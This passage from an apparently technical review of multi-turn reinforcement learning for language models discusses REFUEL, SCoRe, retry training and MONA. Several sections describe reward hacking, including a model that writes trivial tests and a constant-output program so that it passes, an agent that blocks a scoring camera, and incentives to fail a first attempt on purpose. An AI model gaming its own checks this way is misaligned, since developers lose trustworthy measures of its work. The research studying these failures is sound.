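As with Mellum2, the label "last reply" is misleading here, because the conversations had different lengths and the last reply could be anywhere from the first to the fifth. The two rows of the two-by-two table differ mainly in how replies were scored. Last-reply training scored a first reply as if the conversation ended there, whereas every-reply training often scored it based on a conversation that continued for several more turns. Nearly half of REFUEL's pairs were still on last replies, where the two kinds of training do the same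 thing.

The simulated user limits what the model could learn from those later turns. It is instructed to predict the user's next question, so it always follows up with one. It has no hidden goal that a clarifying question could uncover, and it never gives up and leaves.

GPT-4's verdicts also don't measure whether the answers are right. In one published example, a user asks for the fewest equal square tiles that cover a floor of 847 by 777 centimeters. The largest tile that fits exactly has sides of 7 centimeters, so the answer is 13,431. Gao and colleagues present REFUEL's conversation as the most concise, with no repeated calculations. But the model misread one side as 877 centimeters, answered 933, and never corrected the mistake in five turns. The two REBEL models and the 70-billion-parameter model also gave wrong first answers. For reasoning tasks, counting correct answers would have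 been a better test than a judge's preference.

The models are also old. The judge was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and both Llama models date from 2024. A stronger model may need less help with long conversations, so the gains may be smaller, although the mismatch doesn't depend on the model's age.

### When the user's questions are fixed in advance

A second experiment removes the difference in the users. Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from recorded dialogues and asked them in order, whatever the model had replied. The own and borrowed versions then had the same questions, and the versions differed in which replies they trained and who had written the earlier ones. The researchers used a different reward model, trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tested on UltraInteract and on Anthropic's dialogues about being helpful and harmless. These are the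 win rates over whole dialogues, again against the untrained model:

| Training | Anthropic dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last reply, borrowed history | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL, last reply, own history | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL, every reply, borrowed history | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |
| RLOO, last reply, borrowed history | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| RLOO, last reply, own history | 75.0 | 70.2 |
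| RLOO, every reply, borrowed history | 76.2 | 33.3 |

With the same questions, using the model's own earlier replies raised the win rate of last-reply training by 3.0 points on UltraInteract and by about half a point on the Anthropic dialogues, with either method. This comparison estimates the effect of who wrote the earlier replies better than the first experiment does. It may still understate that effect, because 59 per cent of the UltraInteract dialogues had only one turn and so had no earlier replies.

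REFUEL beat last-reply training on the model's own histories by 6.2 points on UltraInteract, more than two standard errors, and by 2.6 points on the Anthropic dialogues. The UltraInteract result is the paper's clearest evidence for scoring early replies by the whole dialogue. The questions stayed the same whatever the model replied, so the benefit must have come through the model's own text, for example from an early solution that later replies could build on.

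Every-reply training on borrowed histories fell to about 34 per cent, a much larger change than any of these gains. Gao and colleagues don't address this drop in their discussion. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the drop happened with both methods. A judge with unusual preferences is also unlikely to be the cause, because these models averaged about −0.25 on the reward score that training was supposed to improve, compared with 0.78 to 0.93 for the others.

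Something specific to this setup must have gone wrong, because the combination of every reply and borrowed histories did no such damage on the Anthropic dialogues, and with a simulated user it worked well on UltraInteract itself. One possible cause is a rule that gave any overlong reply a fixed score of −4 on UltraInteract. If many continuations of the borrowed histories ran over the limit, the penalty would have lowered the average scores and left little other signal for training. This is a guess, but until someone explains the collapse, the 34 per cent should not be taken as a measure of the harm borrowed histories do.

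Newer work suggests that borrowed histories can be good enough. *DRIFT* (2026) generates all its conversations with a fixed reference model before training starts, then fine-tunes on them with weights that depend on the reward. It claims to come close to the results of strong multi-turn reinforcement learning more efficiently. This is compatible with the mismatch argument, because its objective penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, which keeps the histories the model would produce similar to the borrowed ones. Borrowed histories should do more harm when they come from a very different writer or when training changes the model a lot.

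### Judging whole conversations

REFUEL needs a score for a complete conversation, but people find it easier to say which of two conversations went better. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that comparing whole conversations is also more reliable than comparing single replies. They give the examples of a clarifying question, whose value shows only later in the conversation, and a seller's high opening price, which looks like a mistake but may be part of a strategy that raises the final price.

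They tested this with a model that plays a teacher and has to explain a topic to a simulated student, who may prefer lectures, discussion or hands-on activities. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues and supplied the preferences. The researchers then trained small T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, in three versions of the usual method, which fits a reward model to preferences and optimizes against it:

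- One version learned from comparisons of two replies at the same turn, where the judge had to estimate their effect on the rest of the conversation.
- Another also compared two replies, but the software first continued both conversations to the end and the judge compared the results.
- The multi-turn version learned a reward for complete conversations and used it to train all the teacher's replies.

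In comparisons over 1,600 conversations, with three training runs for each method, the multi-turn version won 60 per cent of the time against the first single-reply version and 59 per cent against the second. The two single-reply versions were almost equal, at 51.5 to 48.5. Continuing the conversations before judging the replies therefore brought no clear benefit by itself. This is surprising because REFUEL relies on the same idea.

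One explanation from Shani and colleagues is that such judgments go out of date. A comparison reflects how the starting model would have continued the conversation. If asking the student a question didn't help at first because the model didn't use the answer, the comparison still counts against asking after the model has learned to use answers. REFUEL avoids much of this problem by generating new conversations with the current model in each round.

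The size of the advantage depended heavily on the model and the judge. When Gemini Ultra was the judge, the multi-turn version beat the first single-reply version 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 82 per cent with the larger. When the judge was Flan-T5, a small model, the multi-turn version won 79 per cent of comparisons with the model before reinforcement learning, fewer than the 84 per cent won by the single-reply version it had beaten. Preferences between conversations need not form a single ranking, so a win over one opponent is weak evidence of how a method would do against another.

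Shani and colleagues' own method, MTPO, replaces the reward model with a preference model. The current model holds two conversations on the same topic, and the preference model estimates which is better. A variant of MTPO beat the multi-turn reward version 71 per cent of the time with the smaller teacher and 86 per cent with the larger one, again with Gemini Ultra as the judge. Both methods trained every reply and judged whole conversations, so the gains come from using the preferences differently. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and list the small models and artificial environments as limitations.

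Safety is another reason to look at whole conversations, because a series of replies can add up to something harmful even if each one looks acceptable. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used REFUEL's loss to train two 7-billion-parameter chat models against another model that tried to draw out harmful content over up to five turns. The reward balanced safety with helpfulness, and the training data included harmless requests. They report that three rounds of training improved safety in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, without reducing general ability or increasing refusals of harmless requests. They tested the whole framework, which also generated new conversations in each round, so the result doesn't show how much the loss for earlier replies contributed.

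### A longer conversation does not repair a faulty score

All these methods depend on a score or preference from another model. If that model gives high scores to behavior the designer did not want, the chatbot will learn to earn a high reward through that behavior, which is known as reward hacking. Training on whole conversations might seem to help, because a reward model given the earlier replies may detect that the chatbot keeps repeating the behavior.

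Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a model that acts as a clinical counselor. Their reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, and they used MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, as an outside check. They first trained the counselor in the usual way, with one new reply to each recorded history. The reward rose throughout, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

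They then trained the model on up to four replies, which it produced by continuing a recorded conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it, and the average score set one advantage for all the replies. Much as in single-reply training, MindEval scores rose at first and then declined while the reward kept going up. Baldo and colleagues describe some of the same exploits in both settings, with the model stacking several questions in one reply and offering the patient options to choose from.

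This is less surprising given how they combined the scores. Suppose the reward model gives an extra 0.2 points to any reply that ends with a choice between two options. A model that does this in all four replies raises the average by 0.2, the same amount it would gain in training on one reply. Averaging removes such a bias only if the reward model scores the later repetitions lower, and here it evidently didn't lower them enough. The experiment covers one task and one way of sharing out the reward. REFUEL's single score for a complete conversation might detect repetition better, but it would also come from a reward model.

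Gao and colleagues' results show a small sign of the same problem. In the UltraInteract experiment with fixed questions, REBEL's last-reply training on borrowed histories had the highest average reward-model score, 0.93. REFUEL scored 0.87 but won 79.6 per cent of its comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge, against 70.4 per cent for REBEL.

Changing the score during training did help Baldo and colleagues. Every few steps, another language model read a sample of replies, looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and wrote penalties for them. With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high in multi-turn training as well.

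## Training a first attempt and its correction together

In a retry task, a model answers a question, is asked to try again, and answers again. Training on the second attempt can change the first in two ways. Training may give the first attempt credit for the second's outcome, as REFUEL does for early replies. Also, the same network writes both attempts, so what it learns from one carries over to the other.

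Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method called SCoRe for this task in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They tell the model only that there might be an error in its solution, so it has to decide whether to change its answer. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 per cent of 500 competition mathematics problems at its first attempt but only 41.4 per cent at its second. It corrected 23 wrong answers and made 79 right ones wrong.

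### Why copying corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised training on transcripts the model had generated. One method, STaR, keeps the transcripts in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other, Pair-SFT, joins a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem as if the second were a correction of the first. They also tested each method with extra transcripts in which both attempts were right.

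| Training (per cent of problems) | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-right transcripts | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-right transcripts | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The answer changes in every STaR transcript, and the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding transcripts in which both attempts are right prevented most of those errors, but the model then fixed only 13 wrong answers. Pair-SFT did best, fixing 27 wrong answers and changing 18 right ones to wrong, but a net gain of nine problems could easily be luck. When the transcripts with two right attempts were added to its training data, Pair-SFT changed no results.

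Kumar and colleagues identify two failures. In the first, which they call behavior collapse, the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then leaves it more or less unchanged. In the second, distribution shift, the model learns to correct the mistakes in its training transcripts, which an older version of itself wrote, but not the mistakes it makes after training. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its own.

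A programming test shows the same mismatch. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1 per cent at the first attempt to 54.3 per cent at the second.

### Rewarding only the second attempt

Reinforcement learning avoids the distribution shift, because the model practices on its own first attempts. Kumar and colleagues tried it with a reward for the second attempt and no training on the first. Both attempts improved together, but the gap between them stayed small instead of widening as the researchers had expected, because the model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time.

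Last-reply training therefore changed the first reply considerably, although the first reply was not a target. To write a better second answer, the model has to get better at solving problems, and it uses the same skill in its first attempt. Once its first answers to the training problems are usually right, copying them into the second reply earns as much reward as correcting mistakes would. But only a model that has learned to correct mistakes benefits from a second attempt on new problems.

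SCoRe tries to make copying less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt while holding the first attempt close to what the untrained model would write:

objective = r₂ − β · (distance between the new and old first attempts)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 otherwise. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. For mathematics, the researchers gave the penalty on this distance ten times the weight of the usual penalty, which keeps the whole model near its starting version. Because the added penalty keeps the first answers from changing much, the model can increase its reward only by writing better second answers.

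The second stage trains both attempts for correctness and adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward, which becomes

r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ is the first attempt's score and α is a positive constant. The bonus rewards turning a wrong answer into a right one and penalizes the reverse.

### Whether the bonus pays for failing first

The bonus seems to give the model an incentive to get its first answer wrong and then correct it. If the constant is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, while two right answers earn 2. Kumar and colleagues set the constant to 10, which makes the difference much larger.

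| Attempts | First attempt's reward | Second attempt's reward (α = 2) | Total (α = 2) | Second attempt's reward (α = 10) | Total (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 | −10 | −9 |

An appendix to the paper explains that SCoRe trains each attempt on its own immediate reward, which amounts to discounting later rewards to zero. The first attempt gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever happens next, so the bonus never rewards it for failing. If training credited the total reward to both attempts, a model that knew the answer could get 11 points instead of 2 by first getting it wrong on purpose. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0 per cent with or without the bonus.

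This also means that, on average, the bonus has the same effect on the second attempt as multiplying its score by 11. The first attempt is already fixed when the model writes the second. After a wrong first attempt, a right second one earns 11 and a wrong one 0. After a right first attempt, a right second one earns 1 and a wrong one −10. The difference is 11 in both cases. The term −10r₁ doesn't depend on the second attempt, so it cancels out of the average update and affects only the noise. The bonus therefore makes the second attempt count for more relative to the first attempt and to the penalties for changing the model, but it doesn't make spoiling a right answer any worse than failing to fix a wrong one.

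Kumar and colleagues tried crediting the first attempt with 0.8 of the second attempt's reward, using a constant of 1. The first attempt then earns 1.8 points if both answers are right and 1.6 if only the second is. The model therefore had no incentive to fail the first attempt, and it again learned to leave its answers unchanged. A constant of 10 would be much riskier, because the scores would be 1.8 and 8.8 and the model would earn more by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it.

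Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, also describe SCoRe as scoring each attempt separately. They warn that a model rewarded only for improving could learn to make its first answer worse. Yet their method, CoCoS, gives both attempts one shared reward. For two attempts and their chosen settings, it simplifies to r₂ − r₁/2, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. A program that fails every test and is then fully repaired earns 1, while two fully correct programs earn 0.5, so a model that could reliably repair its programs would earn more by getting the first one wrong.

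Cho and colleagues nevertheless report better first attempts. This may be because their small models rarely change an answer. A model that always repeats its first answer gets a reward of 0.5 if the program is correct and 0 if it fails every test, so training still rewards correct first attempts.

### What SCoRe gained

After both stages, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 60.0 per cent of the mathematics problems at its first attempt and 64.4 per cent at its second. It corrected 29 wrong answers and changed seven right answers to wrong ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. On 164 programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent between attempts, compared with 53.7 to 56.7 per cent before training.

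The paper's main result for mathematics is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts; after training, it rose by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from the model less often changing right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell by 14.4 points, while the share it fixed rose by only 1.2. The 1.2-point rise slightly understates the progress, because the trained model had fewer wrong first answers to fix. It fixed 14.5 per cent of them, up from about 10 per cent.

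Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |

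Joint training differs most clearly from training on single attempts, which gave slightly better first answers but worse answers after a retry. The effects of the first stage and the bonus are less certain. Without the bonus, the model solved nine fewer problems on the second attempt, and without the first stage it solved 15 fewer, but each result appears to come from a single training run.

Whether the first stage works also depends on the model. When Cho and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. When this model's second attempt was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first 93 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If both attempts are nearly the same, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing. Training did not collapse when Cho and colleagues fine-tuned the model beforehand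 to write second attempts that differed from its first ones.

### Telling the model that it was wrong

SCoRe's retry message doesn't indicate whether the first answer was right, so repeating that answer is often a good choice. Later projects ended the conversation as soon as the model gave a right answer, and otherwise told it to try again. In that setup, repeating an earlier answer never earns a reward, because every earlier answer was wrong.

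Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small mathematics model this way, allowing one to five attempts per question with no penalty for using more. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 45.6 per cent with one attempt to 52.5 per cent with two. When the same model was trained on single attempts, a second attempt raised its accuracy only from 42.3 to 43.2 per cent.

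In the paper's detailed results, the retry-trained model also had the better average with a single attempt, 45.4 per cent against 43.5. That lead comes entirely from two tests, where it answered two more questions correctly out of 30 and four more out of 40. It did worse on MATH500 (73.4 per cent against 75.4) and OlympiadBench (33.9 against 37.5), and tied on the fifth test. These results don't support the claim that retry training improves first answers.

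A larger project used the same idea under the name UFO, for "unary feedback as observation". In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when a model trained with single-turn reinforcement learning failed a problem five times, it gave the same answer every time in about 70 per cent of cases. They attribute this to such training concentrating probability on a few answers. In UFO, the model gets up to five attempts, and the reward for a right answer halves with each attempt. A separate penalty grows with the share of attempts that repeat an earlier answer.

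After training on competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a success rate within five attempts of 88.5 per cent with UFO, compared with 79.7 per cent with single-turn training. The rate also rose on tests it had not trained on, from 93.0 to 95.3 per cent for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 32.0 to 40.8 per cent for the harder TheoremQA. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report better results with a single attempt.

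### Tencent's comparison

A few months later, Liu, Song and colleagues at Tencent reached a different conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025). They objected that the UFO researchers had tested the two kinds of model differently. The retry-trained model answered in sequence and was told which answers had failed, while the single-turn model gave several independent answers. The Tencent team tested every model both ways, with eight attempts.

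They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and compared three versions of retry training. The first updated the model on all attempts, with a reward of 1 if the last one was right. The second used the same reward but updated the model only on the last attempt. The third updated it on all attempts, with a reward that shrank with each extra attempt needed, from 1 to 0.63 to 0.5 and so on. For comparison, they trained models on single attempts.

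When tested with up to eight attempts in sequence, the retry-trained and single-turn models did about equally well. When tested with independent answers, the retry-trained models did clearly worse, except under the shrinking reward, where the difference mostly disappeared. In both tests, retry-trained models updated on all attempts did better than those updated only on the last one. Liu, Song and colleagues call this "counterintuitive", since training on all attempts can reward wrong answers that come before a right one.

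The researchers plot the gap between retry-trained and single-turn models across training steps. But their direct comparison of the three versions of retry training uses accuracy averaged over all steps, so a version that learned faster would score higher even if the final models were equally accurate. The three versions are the same method in single-turn training, so differences between those runs provide the only measure of noise. Two of those runs differed by about two questions out of 1,319, which the researchers attribute to random variation.

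The researchers ran the test with independent answers at temperature zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token every time. Eight answers to the same question should then be practically identical, so the test in effect measures only accuracy at a single attempt. The single-turn model scored about the same on this test as it did with eight attempts in sequence, so it corrected very few of its mistakes. The retry-trained models started lower than the single-turn model but matched it after eight attempts in sequence, so they must have corrected more. Retry training did teach revision in this experiment, but it also made the models' first answers worse.

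### Why all attempts can beat the last

A simple example can account for the order of the Tencent results. Suppose a model gets a question right at its first attempt 80 per cent of the time. If it fails, it succeeds at its second attempt 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise never. Unlike SCoRe, the Tencent methods use one reward for the whole run. GRPO then gives first attempts these average weights:

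| Training | Weight of a right first attempt | Weight of a wrong first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| All attempts, shrinking reward | +0.45 | −1.80 |
| All attempts, constant reward | +0.14 | −0.57 |
| Last attempt only, constant reward | +0.14 | none |

With a constant reward, 98 per cent of runs succeed, and a wrong first attempt lowers the chance of success only from 100 to 90 per cent. Because it does lower that chance, its average weight is negative, as with the crashing edit in the agent runs, even though all-attempt training rewards it whenever the model recovers. Last-attempt training does not train on wrong first attempts, but it still reinforces right ones, because the run ends there.

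Because the reward shrinks, a correct first attempt is clearly better than a correct later one, which brings the weights close to those of single-turn training. This fits the smaller loss in first-attempt accuracy that the Tencent team observed. It may also help explain the better single-attempt results in UFO, where the reward shrinks faster. The example ignores that what the model learns from its second attempts also affects its first attempts.

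### Imitating only the final attempt

*DRIFT* found the opposite, that training on only the final reply of each run worked better than training on every reply. Its developers compared the two versions on MATH500, using the same recorded runs and the same weights for both. They suggest that training on every reply rewarded attempts the checker had already rejected.

This doesn't contradict the Tencent result, because DRIFT uses a supervised loss. For each problem, the starting model generates 16 runs of up to five attempts. Each run gets a weight proportional to e^(10R), where R is 1 for a right answer at the first attempt, 0.9 at the second, 0.81 at the third, and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for repeated answers. A success at the second attempt counts 37 per cent as much as one at the first, and a failure without repetition about 1/22,000 as much. Because no weight is negative, a failed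 run never makes its wrong first attempt less likely. Including a wrong first attempt as a target can only teach the model to imitate it, as with unmasked errors in agent runs.

DRIFT also trains on some wrong answers. It scales the runs' weights to average 1 for each problem, so if all 16 runs fail, their final answers together count as much as those for a problem the model solved. Among these failed runs, one with five different wrong answers counts about 55 times as much as one that repeats the same answer five times, so the model mainly learns from these problems to vary its wrong answers.

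The developers compared several methods under one protocol, with five attempts and the same feedback for all models. These are the percentages solved within five attempts after training on competition mathematics:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: MATH | Qwen2.5-3B: GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B: MATH | Llama 3.1 8B: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 47.9 | 36.8 | 44.9 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 53.5 | 45.1 | 40.9 | 50.2 |
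| Final replies, equal weights | 53.3 | 58.0 | 41.3 | 48.5 |
| SCoRe | 53.0 | 63.2 | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| UFO | 55.5 | 71.2 | 43.1 | 61.6 |
| DRIFT | 55.9 | 72.7 | 45.4 | 60.1 |

On the 5,000 MATH problems, UFO beat single-turn training by about two points with each model, and DRIFT beat it by 2.4 and 4.5 points. These gains are probably real but much smaller than the nine points UFO gained in its developers' main test. They are also easier to reconcile with the Tencent result, since GSM8K leaves little room for improvement. The single-turn model in the UFO experiments already solved 93 per cent of its problems.

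The much larger gains on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options, are weak evidence of better reasoning. The model gets five attempts and is told when an answer is wrong, so a program that answered A, B, C and D in turn would score 100 per cent. Independent random guesses would score about 76 per cent, more than any model in the table. The models mostly got better at not repeating rejected options. *DRIFT* includes examples of such blind guessing. The same problem affects UFO's jump from 66.8 to 85.2 per cent on MMLU, which also has four options per question.

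Starting with DRIFT and finishing with UFO worked better than using either alone. With Qwen2.5-3B and the same total of 200 training steps, the combination solved 60.3 per cent of the MATH problems within five attempts. Replacing DRIFT with equally weighted imitation in the first half gave 58.3 per cent, so some of the benefit came simply from having a supervised phase.

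## Early steps that change how later steps are scored

In a retry task, the checker compares both attempts with the same correct answer, whatever the model wrote first. In other tasks, an early step can change the check. An agent might write the tests that its program has to pass, or move an object in front of a sensor used for scoring. If training credits the early step with the later score, making the check easier can raise the agent's score more than doing better work.

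In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this problem multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through two or more steps, all of which are needed and none of which is enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), addresses only the multi-step kind. It stops counting later rewards when scoring earlier steps.

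### Writing the tests, then the program

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a short programming problem in plain English. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program, and software ran the program on those tests. The setup represents a developer who can't check the code independently and relies on the model for part of the evaluation.

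Each step had its own reward. A fixed copy of Gemini graded the tests, giving each one 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The grader's instructions didn't mention coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests check. The first step's reward was the average of these points plus up to 1 point for writing the right number of tests, all multiplied by 0.1. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

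Suppose a problem needs a program of 200 characters. The model can write varied tests and attempt a real solution, or it can write trivial tests and a program that always returns the same value. With invented but plausible scores, these rules give:

| | Varied tests, real program | Trivial tests, constant output |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's average | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reward for the tests | 0.195 | 0.185 |
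| Share of tests passed | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Length of the program | 200 characters | 35 characters |
| Reward for the program | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Sum | 0.595 | 1.115 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the sum of the scores from both steps. Trivial tests lose 0.01 points at the first step and gain 0.53 at the second, so training makes them more likely. This can happen without the model planning it, because some of the tests it samples happen to be easier, runs with easier tests end with higher scores, and each update raises the probability of similar tests. Once the tests are easy, shorter and cruder programs pass them, which further increases the reward for easy tests.

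The published transcripts show this happening gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning wrote better programs than at the start, but its tests were already narrower than those of the MONA model. For a problem that involved capitalizing the first and last letter of every word in a string, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning responded to a sorting problem with a program that returned the list unchanged and ten copies of one test, whose input was the already sorted list from 1 to 5. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Later, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

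Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the penalty for long code encouraged this. Returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which raises the score by 0.016 points, so the hack scored slightly higher even on a problem the model could easily have solved.

### Measured reward and true performance

The researchers trained with ten random seeds per method and gave both methods the same rewards. They also scored the programs on separate, high-quality tests not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the separate tests, where MONA's did much better. The researchers plotted these results as curves without giving the numbers. Both kinds of model tried the hack during training, so MONA's models didn't avoid it simply because they had never found it.

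The MONA model's improvement in programming may partly reflect learning to disregard an instruction. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They report that without this instruction, ordinary reinforcement learning still led to the hack, but the model learned nothing new with MONA. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA avoids this hack than that it improves programming.

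### Each step trained on its own reward

If rᵢ is the reward at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at that step to maximize the expected value of

rᵢ + γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the run, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Myopic optimization keeps only rᵢ, which is the same as setting γ to zero. To do this with a language model, the software cuts each recorded run into one-step episodes before computing the update. Every step is still a training target, unlike in last-reply training. SCoRe trained its two attempts in the same way.

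Myopic optimization alone gives a model no reason to prepare for later steps. In the earlier two-turn example, it would favor an immediate answer (0.6 points) over a clarifying question (0.3). Non-myopic approval is meant to solve this. An overseer, which can be a person or a program, estimates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens later. MONA then maximizes

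rᵢ + approvalᵢ.

If the overseer adds 0.4 for a sensible question, asking earns 0.7 and becomes the better choice.

The test-writing experiment used the grader's score as the approval, because tests are useful only for the program that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning also used this score, but the larger reward for the program outweighed it. With MONA, the test-writing step in the table earns 0.195 for varied tests and 0.185 for trivial ones, so the small difference in the grader's score determines which tests training favors.

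### What an early step has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem, using an earlier definition by Everitt and colleagues. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the test for this incentive is whether a path leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that decision.

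Theorem 3.1 applies this to the action at step i. Here sᵢ is the state that the action produces, such as the finished set of tests:

- Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᵢ and all later states and rewards.
- Under MONA, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᵢ and approvalᵢ, but over no later state or reward.

The proof follows the arrows from the action to sᵢ, then to sᵢ₊₁, and so on to some later state sⱼ and its reward rⱼ. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, rⱼ counts toward the action's score, so the agent has an incentive to control everything along that path. Under MONA, the tests still affect how easy the program is to write, but neither the program's reward nor anything that follows from it counts toward the score of the test-writing step.

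The theorem therefore nearly restates the objective. It describes what would raise the agent's score, but a trained network may behave differently. Training the network to make programs pass could also affect how it writes tests, just as training on second attempts affected first attempts in the retry experiments. The theorem doesn't cover such effects because it treats each decision separately. The agent also still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

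### Why MONA's tests were not trivial

Removing the later reward stops the model from gaining by making the program easier to write, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to write varied tests. If the grader had followed its instructions exactly, MONA might even have favored trivial tests, since varied ones are harder to get right. In the MONA model's ten tests for the capitalization problem, two of the three with several words had the wrong expected output. Under the grading rules, eight correct tests and two with valid inputs but wrong outputs average 0.86, while ten copies of one correct test average 1.

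In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, addressed a similar objection. He thought the model's initial habits would favor ordinary tests even if the grader rewarded only correctness. But he thought the main reason was that the actual grader also tended to give more comprehensive tests higher scores. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. Lindner considers the grader's tendency realistic because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd.

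That is plausible, but it means the protection depended on an overseer who at least slightly disliked the first step of the hack, even if the overseer didn't understand how the hack would work. The change in the objective still mattered, because ordinary reinforcement learning led to the hack with the same grader.

### Blocking the camera

A second experiment uses longer runs in a simulated four-by-four grid, where an agent can push two boxes towards a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 for each step. A run lasts at most 50 steps, but a camera ends it early if it detects a box falling in, so the intended behavior is to push in one box. The hack is to block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25, the agent earns 0.90 points for the intended route and 1.75 for the hack.

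To calculate the approval, the researchers first computed the best policy, or rule for choosing moves, under a corrected reward that subtracts a point for each extra box. The approval for a move was the future reward this policy would earn on average after that move. Blocking the camera doesn't increase the reward of a policy that stops after one box, so that move earns no extra approval.

The researchers then varied how many future steps counted, from one to all 50. With one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. As the number grew, the agent began to block the camera from the starting positions where doing so brought reward soonest, and eventually from all of them.

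Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less competent. Counting more future steps compensated for this, and Lindner recalled that roughly five to fifteen steps still gave good behavior without the hack. Random errors are a mild test, because an overseer who consistently overrated the move that blocks the camera would do more damage.

The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, with ten runs per method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these final rates from the data they released:

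| Training | Intended behavior (per cent) | Reward hacking (per cent) | Failure (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 91.5 | 0.7 |
| MONA | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

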